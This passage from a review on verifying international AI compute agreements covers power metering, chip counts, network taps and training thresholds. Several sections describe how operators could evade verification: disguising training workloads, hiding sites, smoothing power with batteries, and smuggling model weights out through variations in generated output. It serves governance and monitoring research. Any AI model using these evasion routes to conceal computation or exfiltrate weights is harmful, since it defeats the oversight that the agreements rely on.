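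Correlation between cards also limits detection. Rahman and Tajdari's detector caught their best disguise 43% of the time. If it caught each card independently at that rate, it would flag at least three of eight cards 74% of the time. But eight cards running the same disguised job would produce similar traces, so the detector might well miss them all. An operator who knew the rule could also hide work on two cards in each server, although this would make training less efficient. Kimpson recorded only one card, so we can't tell from his data how often a detector would misclassify neighbouring cards together. Adding up evidence over time, as *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* proposes, has a similar weakness if one cause affects many windows in a row.

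### Two sceptical reviews

In April 2026, Samar Ansari pointed out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that nobody had published a false-alarm rate for detecting training from power. Ansari considered power monitoring ready for coarse uses, such as noticing a large cluster, but thought that identifying AI work would take more engineering and signals other than power. The review also discusses classifiers that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy from power, network traffic and chip usage, though nobody had systematically tested them against users trying to hide what they were doing.

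Later studies answered some of this. In June, Rahman and Tajdari reported a false-alarm rate of 3.06% per window, and the probe experiments and the building simulation also produced figures. All of them tested disguises too, and some of the disguises worked, which partly supports Ansari's concern.

The evidence only partly answers Ansari's objection that training might look like a climate or molecular simulation. Rahman and Tajdari's recordings included physics simulations, and their detector was still 98% accurate overall, but it used eight other signals as well as power. The probe experiments mostly used short, repeated operations instead of real scientific programs. There is still no false-alarm rate from a working data centre with its usual customers, which is the one a regulator would most want.

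Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, also question whether electricity records can help much with finding hidden sites, which they treat as one part of enforcing an AI agreement, alongside tracking new chips and monitoring known sites. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts around the clock, but so do many factories, and US officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines, some of them far larger. A site with 100 H100s fits in a 12-metre container and draws 100 kilowatts, as many ordinary businesses do. A site with its own generator might not appear in a utility's records at all.

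The 2026 experiments all start with a meter on a known machine or building, so they don't address this problem. Koopmanschap and Barten consider only how large and steady a load is. A training rhythm would be a more specific sign, and Dominion once recorded such a cycle in its grid measurements. But a battery could smooth out the cycle, and a 100-kilowatt site would hardly affect the grid.

They are more optimistic about known sites, where they expect a combination of inspectors, cameras, power and network measurements, and re-execution to be enough. As a fallback, the chips can be switched off if the verifier still has doubts. Their confidence therefore depends at least as much on being able to shut a site down as on the accuracy of any meter.

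### What chip counts and network taps add

A power reading is much more informative if the verifier knows how many chips are behind the meter. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), which examines how cloud companies could help to enforce AI rules, describes a simple way to estimate computation from the number of chips, their top speed and the hours they were available. Assuming full utilisation gives an upper limit:

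operations ≤ number of chips × peak operations per second × seconds available

If each H100 performs at most 10¹⁵ operations a second, 10,000 of them can perform at most 7.8 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days. A verifier could therefore rule out a run of 10²⁶ operations in that time without any meter. If meters then showed that the chips were idle half the time, the limit would fall to 3.9 × 10²⁵. The meters would only have to distinguish idle chips from busy ones, which is much easier than recognising training. Estimating how much computation a busy chip is doing is more difficult, because power doesn't rise in proportion to performance. *Governing Through the Cloud* suggests that calibrating each type of device could help.

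Network taps can also provide evidence of what the chips produced, which a power meter can't. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device for every data link between a data centre and the outside world. The device computes hashes, which are short digital fingerprints, of the data passing through and sends only these to the verifier. The verifier can later pick some of the hashes and require the operator to send the original data to a secure facility. The facility checks that the data matches the hashes, so the operator can't substitute other data, and re-runs the declared work to see whether it gives the same results.

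A tap at the edge of the site records nothing about work whose results stay inside. If 1,000 cards secretly trained a model for a month, no unusual data would have to leave until the operator moved the finished model, but a power meter would record the energy the cards used throughout the month. Cankaya and colleagues accept that their device needs a separate check on how much computation the chips perform. Power metering could be that check, and the taps could help establish how much of the energy went to declared work.

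An operator might also get the finished model past the taps by hiding its data in the small variations that occur when a model generates text. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that 200,000 GPUs working at full capacity could leak 40 megabits a second this way, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. They suggest making the model's output exactly reproducible, which would remove most of the variation. They expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months, with parts costing less than labour, but the design still needs practical testing.

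Taps between the chips inside a data centre could record the exchange of gradients directly, but Baker and colleagues warn that tapping all this traffic would mean redesigning proprietary hardware, some of it built into the same package as the chip. The verifier would also need the keys to any encrypted data. A current probe avoids both problems but provides much less information.

A cheaper option is to restrict the network. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of, say, 128 chips with fast connections inside each group and slow ones to everything else. The slow connections can carry users' text, but they can't efficiently carry the gradients of a large training run. This makes a run across thousands of chips difficult even if its power draw is perfectly disguised. The restriction could also obstruct permitted work that moves a lot of data, such as generating video. New training methods that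 need less communication could make it less effective.

### Smaller training runs

All these checks become harder as the runs that matter get smaller. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that better algorithms reduce the computation needed to give a model dangerous capabilities. A rule that applied only above 10²⁶ operations could therefore gradually stop covering the models it was written for, even if a verifier counted operations perfectly.

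Governments could choose a lower threshold. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for international agreements, four of which set limits on training computation, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. The next table shows how much the choice of threshold matters. Its last two columns are again only a rough extrapolation, applying the hidden-compute bounds that Kimpson and colleagues found for a single A100 to a site with 10,000 of them.

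| Size of run | H100s needed to finish in 90 days at 40% utilisation | Time to hide it if 41% of capacity is available | Time to hide it if 5.9% is available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ operations | 32,000 | 900 days | 17 years |
| 10²⁵ operations | 3,200 | 90 days | 1.7 years |
| 10²⁴ operations | 320 | 9 days | 63 days |

An operator limited to 5.9% of its capacity would take so long to reach a threshold of 10²⁶ that the hidden model would probably be obsolete before it was finished. It could reach a threshold of 10²⁴ in about two months, even though the verifier had met every condition for the tightest bound.

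Smaller runs would also be harder to detect with a building meter. At a site with 100,000 H100s, the 10²⁶ run in the table would use about a third of the chips, but the 10²⁵ run would use only about 3%. In the simulation of building meters, the main training run always used at least 20% of the AI power. Network limits would also be much less useful, since a single group of 128 H100s at full speed could complete a run of 10²⁴ operations in about 90 days.

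Koopmanschap and Barten argue that monitoring known sites should remain fairly effective as thresholds fall, because the verifier watches each chip individually. This is reasonable for a probe that detects training, since a card's power draw need not depend on how many other cards share the run or how long it lasts. The argument doesn't work for estimates of total computation, because a fixed margin of error could hide more forbidden runs as the threshold falls. A probe that only detects training can't determine whether a run exceeds the threshold. For that, the verifier would still have to work out which cards belonged to the same run and add up their computation over weeks.

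Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to fail first. Satellites can find most sites with at least 10,000 H100s if nobody tries to conceal them, but they are much less reliable for smaller ones. At 40% utilisation, 10,000 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁵ operations in about a month. A run of 10²⁴ operations would need only a few hundred chips for 90 days, and no meter would record it unless someone found the site.

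Baker and colleagues conclude that sensors outside the chip are best suited to the early years of an agreement, when dangerous models still need so much computation that a verifier can tolerate a fairly large error. They suggest this period could last longer if society became better at withstanding harm from AI, because a model would then need more computation to be dangerous.
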